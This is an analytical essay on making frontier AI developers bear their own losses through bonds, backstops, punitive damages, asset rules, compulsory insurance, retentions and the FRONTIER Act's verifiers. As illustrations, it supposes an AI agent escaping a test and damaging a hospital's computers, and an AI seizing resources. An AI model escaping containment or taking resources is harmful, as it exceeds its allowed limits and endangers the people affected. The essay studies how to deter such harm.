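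Whether the bonds leave the first loss with the developer depends on what triggers the payment. A court award above the developer's retention would be an accurate trigger but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would release the money quickly but might not match the damage. If it released $100 million after an incident that cost the developer $30 million, the developer could profit from its own failure unless the surplus went back to the investors. Paying when AI losses across the industry pass a threshold would avoid arguments over blame but let a careless developer benefit along with everyone else. Reti and Weil favour a combination in which a measured event would move the money into escrow and a court would have to confirm liability before anyone received it.

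### Government backstops

A *backstop* is a promise, usually by a government, to pay losses above what private parties can bear. After insurers withdrew from terrorism cover, Congress created one in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Insurers must offer the cover, and the government shares the cost of any attack that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism.

Each insurer first pays claims equal to a fifth of the premiums it collected the year before on the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the remainder. An insurer with $2 billion in premiums and $1.4 billion in claims would pay the first $400 million and a fifth of the next $1 billion, for a total of $600 million. The government would pay the other $800 million and could recover some of it later through a surcharge on policyholders.

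The terrorism programme makes insurers, rather than the companies they insure, bear the first loss. Copying it for AI would protect insurers without making frontier developers more careful, even though developers have a great deal of influence over whether their models fail. This is less of a problem for terrorism, because owners of office towers have little influence over whether terrorists attack. Trout and colleagues also call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

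CSIS prefers the nuclear model, in which public money covers only losses above what the industry pays. It cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues in which a private layer pays the first $500 million, an industry pool pays the next few tens of billions, and the government pays the rest. If the pool held $20 billion, five developers would owe $4 billion each.

CSIS describes the nuclear industry's first layer as a private retention, but ANI's insurance pays it, so the reactor owner bears very little of the loss. An AI law that copied this arrangement would leave developers bearing very little too. To make them bear the first loss, the law would have to forbid them to insure some part of the $500 million.

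Congress would also have to define the disaster in advance, to avoid disputes like the one between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack was an act of war. They settled only in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. CSIS wants the law to specify which model failures count, how large the total loss must be, and who certifies it. It proposes first building a national database of AI incidents, to give Congress some evidence for setting the thresholds.

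According to CSIS, the backstop would cost nothing if private insurers proved able to cover AI. But a backstop can be expensive even before anyone claims on it, because it creates moral hazard among developers and insurers.

Trout and colleagues reply that the government is already exposed. It can't credibly say it would refuse to help disaster victims or rescue a vital industry, so developers already benefit from a free, unwritten backstop. With a written one, the government could charge developers a fee and require better security and more openness. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of frontier models, which no private company could produce. This argument is persuasive if the government charges and sets conditions, but a free backstop would only formalize the existing moral hazard.

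### A public insurer of last resort

A government that charged for its backstop would have to set a price. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, criticises what the American government once charged nuclear plants for its guarantee, because the fees depended only on a plant's maximum power output. An owner couldn't lower them by running the plant more safely.

Trout proposes a compulsory public scheme in which developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on the risk of a disaster too big for private insurance. If a model had a 0.05% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage, the fee would equal the expected loss of $1 billion. Under ordinary liability alone, a developer with $249 billion in cash could pay no more than that, so its expected payment would be about $125 million. A $300 million precaution that halved the danger would save the developer about $62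 million in expected damages but $500 million in fees, so it would be worth buying only if the developer had to pay the fee.

The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including people who work for the developers. It would pay them using the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a scoring method in which each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. If 30% of experts choose "one in a thousand" but the typical prediction was 15%, that answer's information score is the natural logarithm of 30/15, about 0.69. An expert who believes that most others are answering honestly does best by answering honestly too.

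Developers would have a reason to understate the danger, since their answers could affect their own fees. Trout suggests larger rewards for good answers, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Under the second remedy, however, a developer could exaggerate the danger to raise its rivals' fees without raising its own. Trout would therefore have independent experts make up the vast majority of those surveyed, and would fine anyone who colluded.

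The survey's questions matter as much as the scoring. Trout's example question is how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. If the survey asked only about computing power, two developers who used the same amount would pay the same fee, however careful they were. Trout criticizes the nuclear fees for the same reason.

The money could pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone. Trout recommends *quadratic financing*, in which the government tops up private contributions so that a project receives the square of the sum of their square roots. In an earlier example, a $100 million project would save each of five developers $40 million. If each contributes $4 million, the project receives (5 × √$4 million)², or $100 million. The government adds $80 million of this, and each developer gets a $40 million benefit for $4 million. If a single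 developer gave $20 million and the others gave nothing, the government would add nothing.

The scheme would leave the developer's first loss unchanged, because it covers only disasters that private insurance can't. Above that level the developer would owe only the fee, so its incentive to take care would depend on how accurately the fee reflected the risk. Trout also concedes that if a disaster threatened human survival, the government itself would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages. The fee could still discourage developers from risking such a disaster, even though it couldn't compensate anyone afterward.

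### Punitive damages for near misses

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil proposes a different way to charge developers for disasters that nobody could pay for afterwards. When a model does a small amount of harm in a way that could have been far worse, a court would order its developer to pay *punitive damages*. These are damages beyond the victim's loss, and they would equal a share of the expected cost of the catastrophe.

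Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and does $5 million of damage to a hospital's computers. Experts persuade a jury that releasing the model carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. That is an expected 100 deaths, or $1 billion at $10 million a life, roughly the figure that American regulators use. If a model like this could be expected to lead to ten small cases before anyone fixed it, the award in each case should include a tenth of that $1 billion. The developer would pay the hospital $100 million on top of the $5 million for the damage.

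American courts would not award that much today. They allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive awards of more than nine times the victim's loss will rarely be constitutional. In this example the limit would be $45 million.

The award also depends heavily on numbers that experts dispute. If the jury accepted that the model also had a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected deaths would rise by 8,000 and the total award would rise from $1 billion to $81 billion. Weil replies that juries need only be right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. Trout doubts that such awards would be consistent enough to guide anyone, and suspects that developers would consider good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures.

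Another risk is that companies would learn to prevent the warning signs but not the disasters. The table compares a precaution that halves the number of small cases with one that halves the chance of the catastrophe. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Precaution | Small cases | Chance of catastrophe | Total bill if every case adds $100 million | Total bill if courts adjust for the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
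| None | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| Prevents half the small failures | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 525 | 1,025 |
| Halves the chance of catastrophe | 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 1,050 | 550 |

If courts always added $100 million, the developer would save $525 million by suppressing small failures and nothing by making the catastrophe less likely. Suppressing small failures would also leave the public with fewer warnings. If courts adjusted the award, the developer would save $500 million by reducing the real danger and only $25 million by suppressing small failures. But to adjust it, a court would have to know how many small cases to expect and how each precaution had changed the odds.

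Weil proposes putting the heaviest punitive damages on cases where preventing a smaller harm would also have made a catastrophe less likely. In Chen's economic model, making developers pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can stop them from giving AI too much autonomy, but liability can't produce the right amount of research aimed specifically at extreme risks, and regulation may do better.

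Punitive damages would increase the developer's first loss, especially in states such as California and New York, which don't let insurers pay them. But they wouldn't add to the funds available after a catastrophe. The money would go to the hospital in the small case, leaving the developer with less to pay later victims.

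## How could a law make developers keep the first loss?

A nuclear-style pool or a government backstop could leave a careless developer paying almost nothing, so a legislature that wants developers to bear the first loss has to require it by law. It could shut out companies with too little money, make companies buy insurance, or require them to leave part of each loss uninsured.

### A minimum level of assets

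Shavell (2005) explains in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that an asset rule addresses the judgment-proof problem by keeping out the companies with the least to lose. In Shavell's model, the government can see how much money a company has, but not how careful it is or how much it gains from its activity.

Suppose an activity has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm, whatever precautions a company takes, so the expected harm is $10 million. Two thirds of companies would gain $5 million from the activity and one third would gain $15 million, so only that last third should take part. But a company with less than $50 million in assets expects to pay less than $5 million in damages, so it will go ahead even for a gain of $5 million.

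A rule that every company must have at least $50 million solves this problem, but it also shuts out a company with $30 million that would have gained $15 million. Shutting that company out costs society $5 million.

Shavell proves that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the harm a company could do. When the minimum is almost as high as the harm, lowering it slightly admits only companies that have nearly the right incentives. Those that create value add a real gain, and the rest cause almost no net loss. A law therefore shouldn't require $100 billion in assets from every developer whose model could do $100 billion of damage. The best minimum is higher if companies can raise money to meet it, which AI developers can do more easily than most.

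The rule doesn't change how companies that pass it behave. A developer with $20 billion would be just as careful without a law that would have stopped it if it had only $10 billion.

The precautions in Shavell's model only make accidents less likely. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, study precautions that reduce the damage instead. They find that it can be best to ban judgment-proof parties, meaning those who can't pay in full for the harm they might cause. Their result favours a stricter rule for AI if the main safeguards are gradual release, monitoring and quick withdrawal, which limit damage.

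### Compulsory insurance

Most compulsory insurance laws that Shavell examined let a company count its own money towards the required sum and insure the rest. In the example above, if the required sum is $100 million, every company bears the full expected harm of $10 million through its premium and the money it still has at stake. Companies that would gain only $5 million therefore do not operate. The company with $30 million can now buy cover, operate and gain its $15 million.

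If insurers can see how careful their customers are, the best insurance rule always does better than the best asset rule, because insurers can then charge careful customers lower premiums. If insurers can't see this, compulsory insurance can make things worse.

In another of Shavell's examples, a precaution costs $2.49 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million loss from 15% to 10%. Under an asset rule of $50 million, a company with $50 million takes the precaution because it reduces the company's own expected loss by 5% of $50 million, or $2.5 million. The precaution and the remaining expected harm cost $12.49 million in total. The company would gain $13 million from the activity, so society is slightly better off if it operates.

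Now suppose the law requires the company to have $100 million in assets and cover combined. The insurer can't see whether the company takes the precaution, so it charges for a 15% risk. The company buys about $58.8 million of cover for $8.8 million, which leaves it with $41.2 million of its own. The precaution would save it only $2.06 million, so it isn't worth taking. The premium and the company's own expected payments come to $15 million, more than the $13 million it would gain by operating, so it closes.

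The premium itself reduced what the company had to lose. This effect is tiny for a developer with $130 billion but could matter for a start-up.

Shavell also finds that neither rule is usually worthwhile when a company harms only its own customers, because customers who understand the danger will pay less for the product. This supports a mandate covering harm to outsiders more than one covering bad advice to users.

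Insurance also can't replace liability. Weil and Arnold point out that if developers don't have to pay for a harm, a policy covering it will cost them little, no matter how dangerous their models are.

### A retention that nobody may insure

Under either rule, a developer can still choose to insure nearly all of its losses. To prevent this, a law would have to forbid insurance for part of each loss. Shavell notes that banning liability insurance can make risk-averse companies more careful, and that the law already forbids insurance against criminal fines and some civil penalties. A legislature could forbid developers from insuring the first part of a loss and require them to insure the next part.

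A retention set at a single dollar figure would suit few developers. A retention of $500 million is about 0.4% of the assets of a developer with $130 billion, a quarter of the assets of one with $2 billion, and ten times the assets of one with $50 million. A retention of 10% of assets would be $13 billion, $200 million and $5 million respectively, which all three could pay.

### Where Weil and Trout disagree

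Gabriel Weil and Cristian Trout both want compulsory insurance for frontier developers, but they disagree about which losses it should cover and who should discipline the developers.

In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (2024), Weil, Pistillo and colleagues had already recommended compulsory cover for some uses of AI. They thought that even well-funded developers were badly placed to bear the worst losses from AI agents without insurance. Three of the seven authors worked for the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa or for Aioi R&D Lab.

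In July 2026 Weil set out how a mandate might work. Each developer would have an annual policy covering its whole operation. A new frontier training run, an open-weight release or an unexpected capability would prompt the insurer to reassess the risk. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, but it wouldn't have to judge any model. Insurers would compete, and one that charged too little would lose money on claims.

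Weil doesn't give a figure for the share of losses developers should keep, but his reasoning could support a very large one. He justifies the insurance mandate partly by the possibility that a court judgment will exceed a developer's liquidation value. A law meant only to cover that excess would start the insurance where the developer's own assets run out, so the developer would bear all losses up to that point.

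Trout relies more on the insurer. He lists deductibles among the tools insurers use against moral hazard, but his proposed mandate doesn't set one. He expects a specialised insurer to make developers careful by inspecting them, setting conditions and paying for safety research.

How much of the first loss a law should make developers keep depends largely on whether founders or insurers are better at judging the danger, because making developers keep a large loss relies on founders to see the danger, while generous cover relies on the insurer to see it.

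Weil's argument from competition works best for losses that happen often. An insurer that undercharges for a rare disaster may profit for years before it discovers the mistake. Weil accepts that premiums will hardly reflect the most extreme losses. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and would hold them liable for false ones.

He also argues that the same precautions often prevent both small and extreme losses. His example is a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which safeguards had been weakened and containment failed. His argument is plausible for security and containment, but a developer could instead spend its money on preventing small, embarrassing failures.

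### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout compares a mandate that he expects to fail with one that he thinks could work.

| Feature | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses using AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms | Many kinds, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophic harms |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
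| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for failures of critical infrastructure, for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harms, or for widespread failures of AI agents |
| Who may provide cover | Almost any insurer, including a pure captive | Only insurers with a strong credit rating, and no pure captives |

Under the broad mandate, Trout expects insurers to compete for customers, wait for claims data and spend little on studying the danger. The richest developers would use captives. The narrow mandate puts so much of an insurer's money at risk on so few customers that waiting for claims data would be a bad strategy.

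Private insurers probably wouldn't supply that much cover, so Trout would have the government encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten them with a worse option, a joint underwriting association, if they didn't. Such an association is a pool that insurers may have to join so that customers can get cover the market won't sell.

Developers should prefer the mutual because it would return any surplus to them and they could lend it their engineers. The pool would charge more and probably invest less in preventing accidents. Either would almost certainly be the only seller, which would encourage it to fund safety research. Trout doesn't want a lack of insurance to stop AI development, so the duty could hardly begin before the mutual or the pool was ready.

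To pay one full $2 billion claim on its first day, a mutual with five members would need $400 million from each member, or help from reinsurers. If one shared flaw led to full claims against all five, it would owe $10 billion. The members would also own the insurer that is supposed to restrain them, and could press it to undercharge. Trout's credit-rating requirement is partly meant to help the insurer resist that pressure.

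Two billion dollars of cover is also too little to influence a major release through price alone. In the earlier example, a month's delay costs the developer $200 million and reduces the chance of a disaster by two percentage points. That cuts the insurer's expected payout by 2% of $2 billion, or $40 million. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving through a lower premium, the developer wouldn't wait, so the insurer would have to make the tests a condition of cover.

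An insurer providing compulsory cover might lobby against wider liability for its customers. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people push for wider liability, and cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence that insurers influenced them.

### Three developers and three losses

The next table compares four rules for a rich developer with $130 billion in assets, a mid-sized one with $2 billion and a start-up with $50 million. The asset rule requires a developer to have $1 billion in assets, and developers that meet it buy no insurance. The other three rules require $2 billion of cover above a retention, which is $1 million, 10% of the developer's assets, or all of its assets. The table assumes that courts hold the developer liable for the whole loss, and it ignores premiums. Each entry shows how much the developer pays, how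 much the insurer pays and how much of the loss victims don't recover, in millions of dollars.

| Developer | Loss | Asset rule | $1 million retention | 10% retention | All assets first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Rich | 10,000 | 10,000 / 0 / 0 | 8,000 / 2,000 / 0 | 10,000 / 0 / 0 | 10,000 / 0 / 0 |
| Rich | 500,000 | 130,000 / 0 / 370,000 | 130,000 / 2,000 / 368,000 | 130,000 / 2,000 / 368,000 | 130,000 / 2,000 / 368,000 |
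| Mid-sized | 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Mid-sized | 10,000 | 2,000 / 0 / 8,000 | 2,000 / 2,000 / 6,000 | 2,000 / 2,000 / 6,000 | 2,000 / 2,000 / 6,000 |
| Mid-sized | 500,000 | 2,000 / 0 / 498,000 | 2,000 / 2,000 / 496,000 | 2,000 / 2,000 / 496,000 | 2,000 / 2,000 / 496,000 |
| Start-up | 100 | Barred | 1 / 99 / 0 | 5 / 95 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| Start-up | 10,000 | Barred | 50 / 2,000 / 7,950 | 50 / 2,000 / 7,950 | 50 / 2,000 / 7,950 |
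| Start-up | 500,000 | Barred | 50 / 2,000 / 497,950 | 50 / 2,000 / 497,950 | 50 / 2,000 / 497,950 |

Under the three insurance rules, whoever pays for a loss has a motive to prevent it.

| Developer | $100 million loss | $10 billion loss | $500 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | The developer, unless its retention is $1 million | Mainly the developer | The developer, for 26% of the harm |
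| Mid-sized | The developer, unless its retention is $1 million | The developer and the insurer, for a fifth each | Hardly anyone |
| Start-up | Mainly the insurer, unless all assets come first | The insurer, for a fifth | Hardly anyone |

The size of the retention matters mostly for the smallest loss. A $10 billion loss ruins the mid-sized developer and the start-up under every rule that lets them operate, so a larger retention gives them no extra reason to prevent it. Even the rich developer pays the same amount for a $500 billion loss whatever its retention.

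Trout's mandate might not apply to the $100 million loss. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. If a mandate used that definition, a $100 million loss would count only if it came from an event that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. Otherwise the developer would bear the loss, unless it had chosen to buy ordinary insurance.

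A large retention for the rich developer also weakens the insurer's motive to prevent losses. If the developer keeps the first $13 billion, the insurer pays nothing towards a $10 billion loss, so it has no financial reason to help prevent one. A legislature could give both parties a reason by making them share each dollar of loss. If the developer kept half of the first $4 billion and the insurer paid the other half, each would pay $50 million of a $100 million loss and $2 billion of a $4 billion loss.

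### A retention scaled to assets

Setting the retention at 10% of assets makes the first loss affordable, but the amount then depends on how rich a developer is, not how dangerous its models are. In the earlier example of a $20 billion disaster, a developer delays its model for a month only if it would bear more than $10 billion of the loss. The rich developer would wait, because its retention is $13 billion. The mid-sized developer's model might be just as dangerous, but it wouldn't wait even if it had to put up all of its $2 billion.

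The law would also have to define assets. Ten percent of Anthropic's assets would be about $25 billion if the law counted only its $249 billion in cash, but $150 billion if it used a market value of $1.5 trillion. The larger amount is 60% of the cash and might be impossible to pay after a crash in the share price. Cash is the safer measure, but a developer can reduce it by paying dividends or prepaying for chips, so the law could use the average over a year and count the cash of the whole corporate group.

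A developer may also have spent the money by the time a claim arrives. The law could require it to keep the retention in a trust, but if idle cash costs 8% a year in lost returns, a $13 billion trust would cost the rich developer about $1 billion a year. That is a lot to spend on making sure that a company with $130 billion can pay. A trust makes more sense for developers that might not exist in five years.

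### Should a captive count?

Trout would bar pure captives from satisfying the mandate, because a captive leaves the developer's own executives in charge. If the richest developers left to insure through their own captives, a mutual would lose its largest members, and smaller developers might find no cover.

Trout works for an insurer, and insurers gain when customers can't insure themselves. But he prefers a mutual owned by the developers, which, like self-insurance, would take this business away from commercial insurers.

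However, if the purpose is to make the developer bear the loss, a captive does that. A law could therefore allow a captive to hold the retention and require an outside insurer to cover losses above it. The mid-sized developer would put $200 million into its captive and buy $2 billion of cover from the mutual. The law would have to stop the captive from lending that money back to the developer.

### Ways around the rule

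A developer could get around a ban on captives through *fronting*. An outside insurer issues the required $2 billion policy and passes 95% of the risk to the developer's captive through reinsurance. As long as the captive can pay, the outside insurer has only $100 million at stake and little reason to inspect anything.

Reinsurance can also remove a loss that the developer is supposed to keep. The mid-sized developer could insure its $200 million retention with its captive, and the captive could buy $190 million of reinsurance, leaving the group to bear only $10 million. To stop this, the law would have to forbid any contract that reimburses the developer or its affiliates for the retained loss, whether it is called insurance, reinsurance or a derivative. The American rule on securitised loans limits hedging in a similar way. But no law could easily stop a shareholder from betting against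 the company's stock.

A developer could also move its riskiest work into a subsidiary. If the rich developer trained a dangerous model in a subsidiary with $50 million, a 10% retention would fall from $13 billion to $5 million. The FRONTIER Act's size tests avoid this problem by adding together the revenue and AI spending of a developer and its affiliates over three years. But the Act's definition of an affiliate, read literally, covers only companies linked through an intermediary, so a subsidiary that the parent owns directly might not count. A retention law would need a broader definition, and it would have to include the parent's money when setting the retention and make the parent pay it.

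Open-weight models are harder to deal with because nobody can recall them. Weil would have the insurer reassess a developer that releases its weights, but the developer could shut down or let its annual policy lapse before the first claim arrives. A law could require the developer to buy several years of cover in advance. At an annual premium of 6% of the limit, $2 billion of cover for ten years would cost $1.2 billion, so few start-ups could afford to release the weights of a powerful model. Users could still download such a model from a country without the rule.

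### The advantage to the largest developers

At the rates Trout expects, $2 billion of cover would cost the rich developer roughly 0.1% of its assets each year, the mid-sized developer 6% to 10%, and the start-up at least 240%. Unless investors paid the premium, the insurance mandate would bar the start-up almost as surely as the asset rule would.

Shavell worries less about companies being unable to pay for insurance than about individuals, because a company can borrow against its future profits. Weil goes further and says that if a developer can't afford the premium for its work, the system is steering it away from work that does society more harm than good.

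That conclusion holds only if the premium is close to the expected harm. Suppose a start-up's model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion loss, so the expected harm is $20 million. If the model creates $50 million of value a year, society is better off with it. But if the insurer charges $120 million, mostly to cover its capital and uncertainty, the start-up can't pay the premium.

Trout suggests that if the mandate applied to smaller developers, the required cover could depend on the scale of their activity. A start-up that needed $20 million of cover would pay $1.2 million to $2 million a year for it. If it caused a $10 billion disaster, the victims would receive at most $70 million from the insurance and all the start-up's assets.

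Compulsory cover may also attract lawsuits, because suing a small company makes more sense when an insurer can pay. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a memo on a personal website, notes that this could help people with good claims but also encourage weak claims. It says the evidence is mixed on whether juries award more against insured defendants.

### Licensed verifiers

Legislatures have so far shown more interest in auditors than in insurers. Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The House referred it to two committees, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records.

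The bill would make each "very large" frontier developer hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private auditor with a federal licence. A developer is very large if it and its affiliates have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. The auditor would report at least every six months on whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risks enough for its models' benefits to outweigh them. If the auditor found an imminent danger, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

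The bill would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation of the verification rules, and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary lists no duty to hold insurance or minimum assets. The bill would override state rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, but would preserve laws that apply to everyone, which should include most negligence and product liability law.

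The size test leaves out the developers most likely to be judgment-proof. A start-up with $50 million wouldn't need a verifier, even if it had trained a frontier model. Exempting small companies makes sense when the requirement is a costly audit, but a legislature that used the same threshold for a retention would exempt the companies with the weakest motive to be careful.

Weil's main objection to the bill is that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. He compares the verifiers to the credit-rating agencies that competed for business by giving good grades to bad securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the AI industry. It also requires the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem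 and recommended an adequate remedy. But enforcing those rules takes officials with the expertise to check the verifiers' judgments, and Weil points out that a lack of such expertise was the reason for using private verifiers.

He would give the job to insurers, who lose money if they approve a dangerous developer. His precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing company. It began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers who would have to pay if faulty wiring burned buildings down. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but they want safe products because the people at risk are usually their customers. That is less often the case for AI developers.

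A developer would also choose its insurer, and could prefer one that asked few questions. Having its own money at stake would limit how lenient the insurer would be, but only for losses it could pay. Weil therefore wants public oversight to continue for extreme losses.

Under California's Senate Bill 813, a developer that met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general would have been shielded from liability suits. Where the shield applied, the developer would have had no first loss to keep, which would have directly weakened its motive to prevent harm. The bill, which the non-profit group Fathom backed, failed this year, according to Weil. Connecticut has passed a milder version, a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

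None of these measures, as Weil describes them, makes a developer insure the harm its models cause. Lawmakers have come closer for particular uses of AI. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to show that they could pay a $5 million judgment from insurance, a bond or their own funds. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law that would require operators of high-risk AI to carry insurance and make them liable for up to €2 million for death or injury. The European Commission left the insurance requirement out of the AI liability law it proposed in 2022, and withdrew that proposal in 2025.

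Weil says Congress could connect verification to insurance by amending the FRONTIER Act. The amendment would also have to set a retention (the first part of a loss, which the developer bears) and bar developers from insuring it. Otherwise, they could buy insurance that covers losses from the first dollar.
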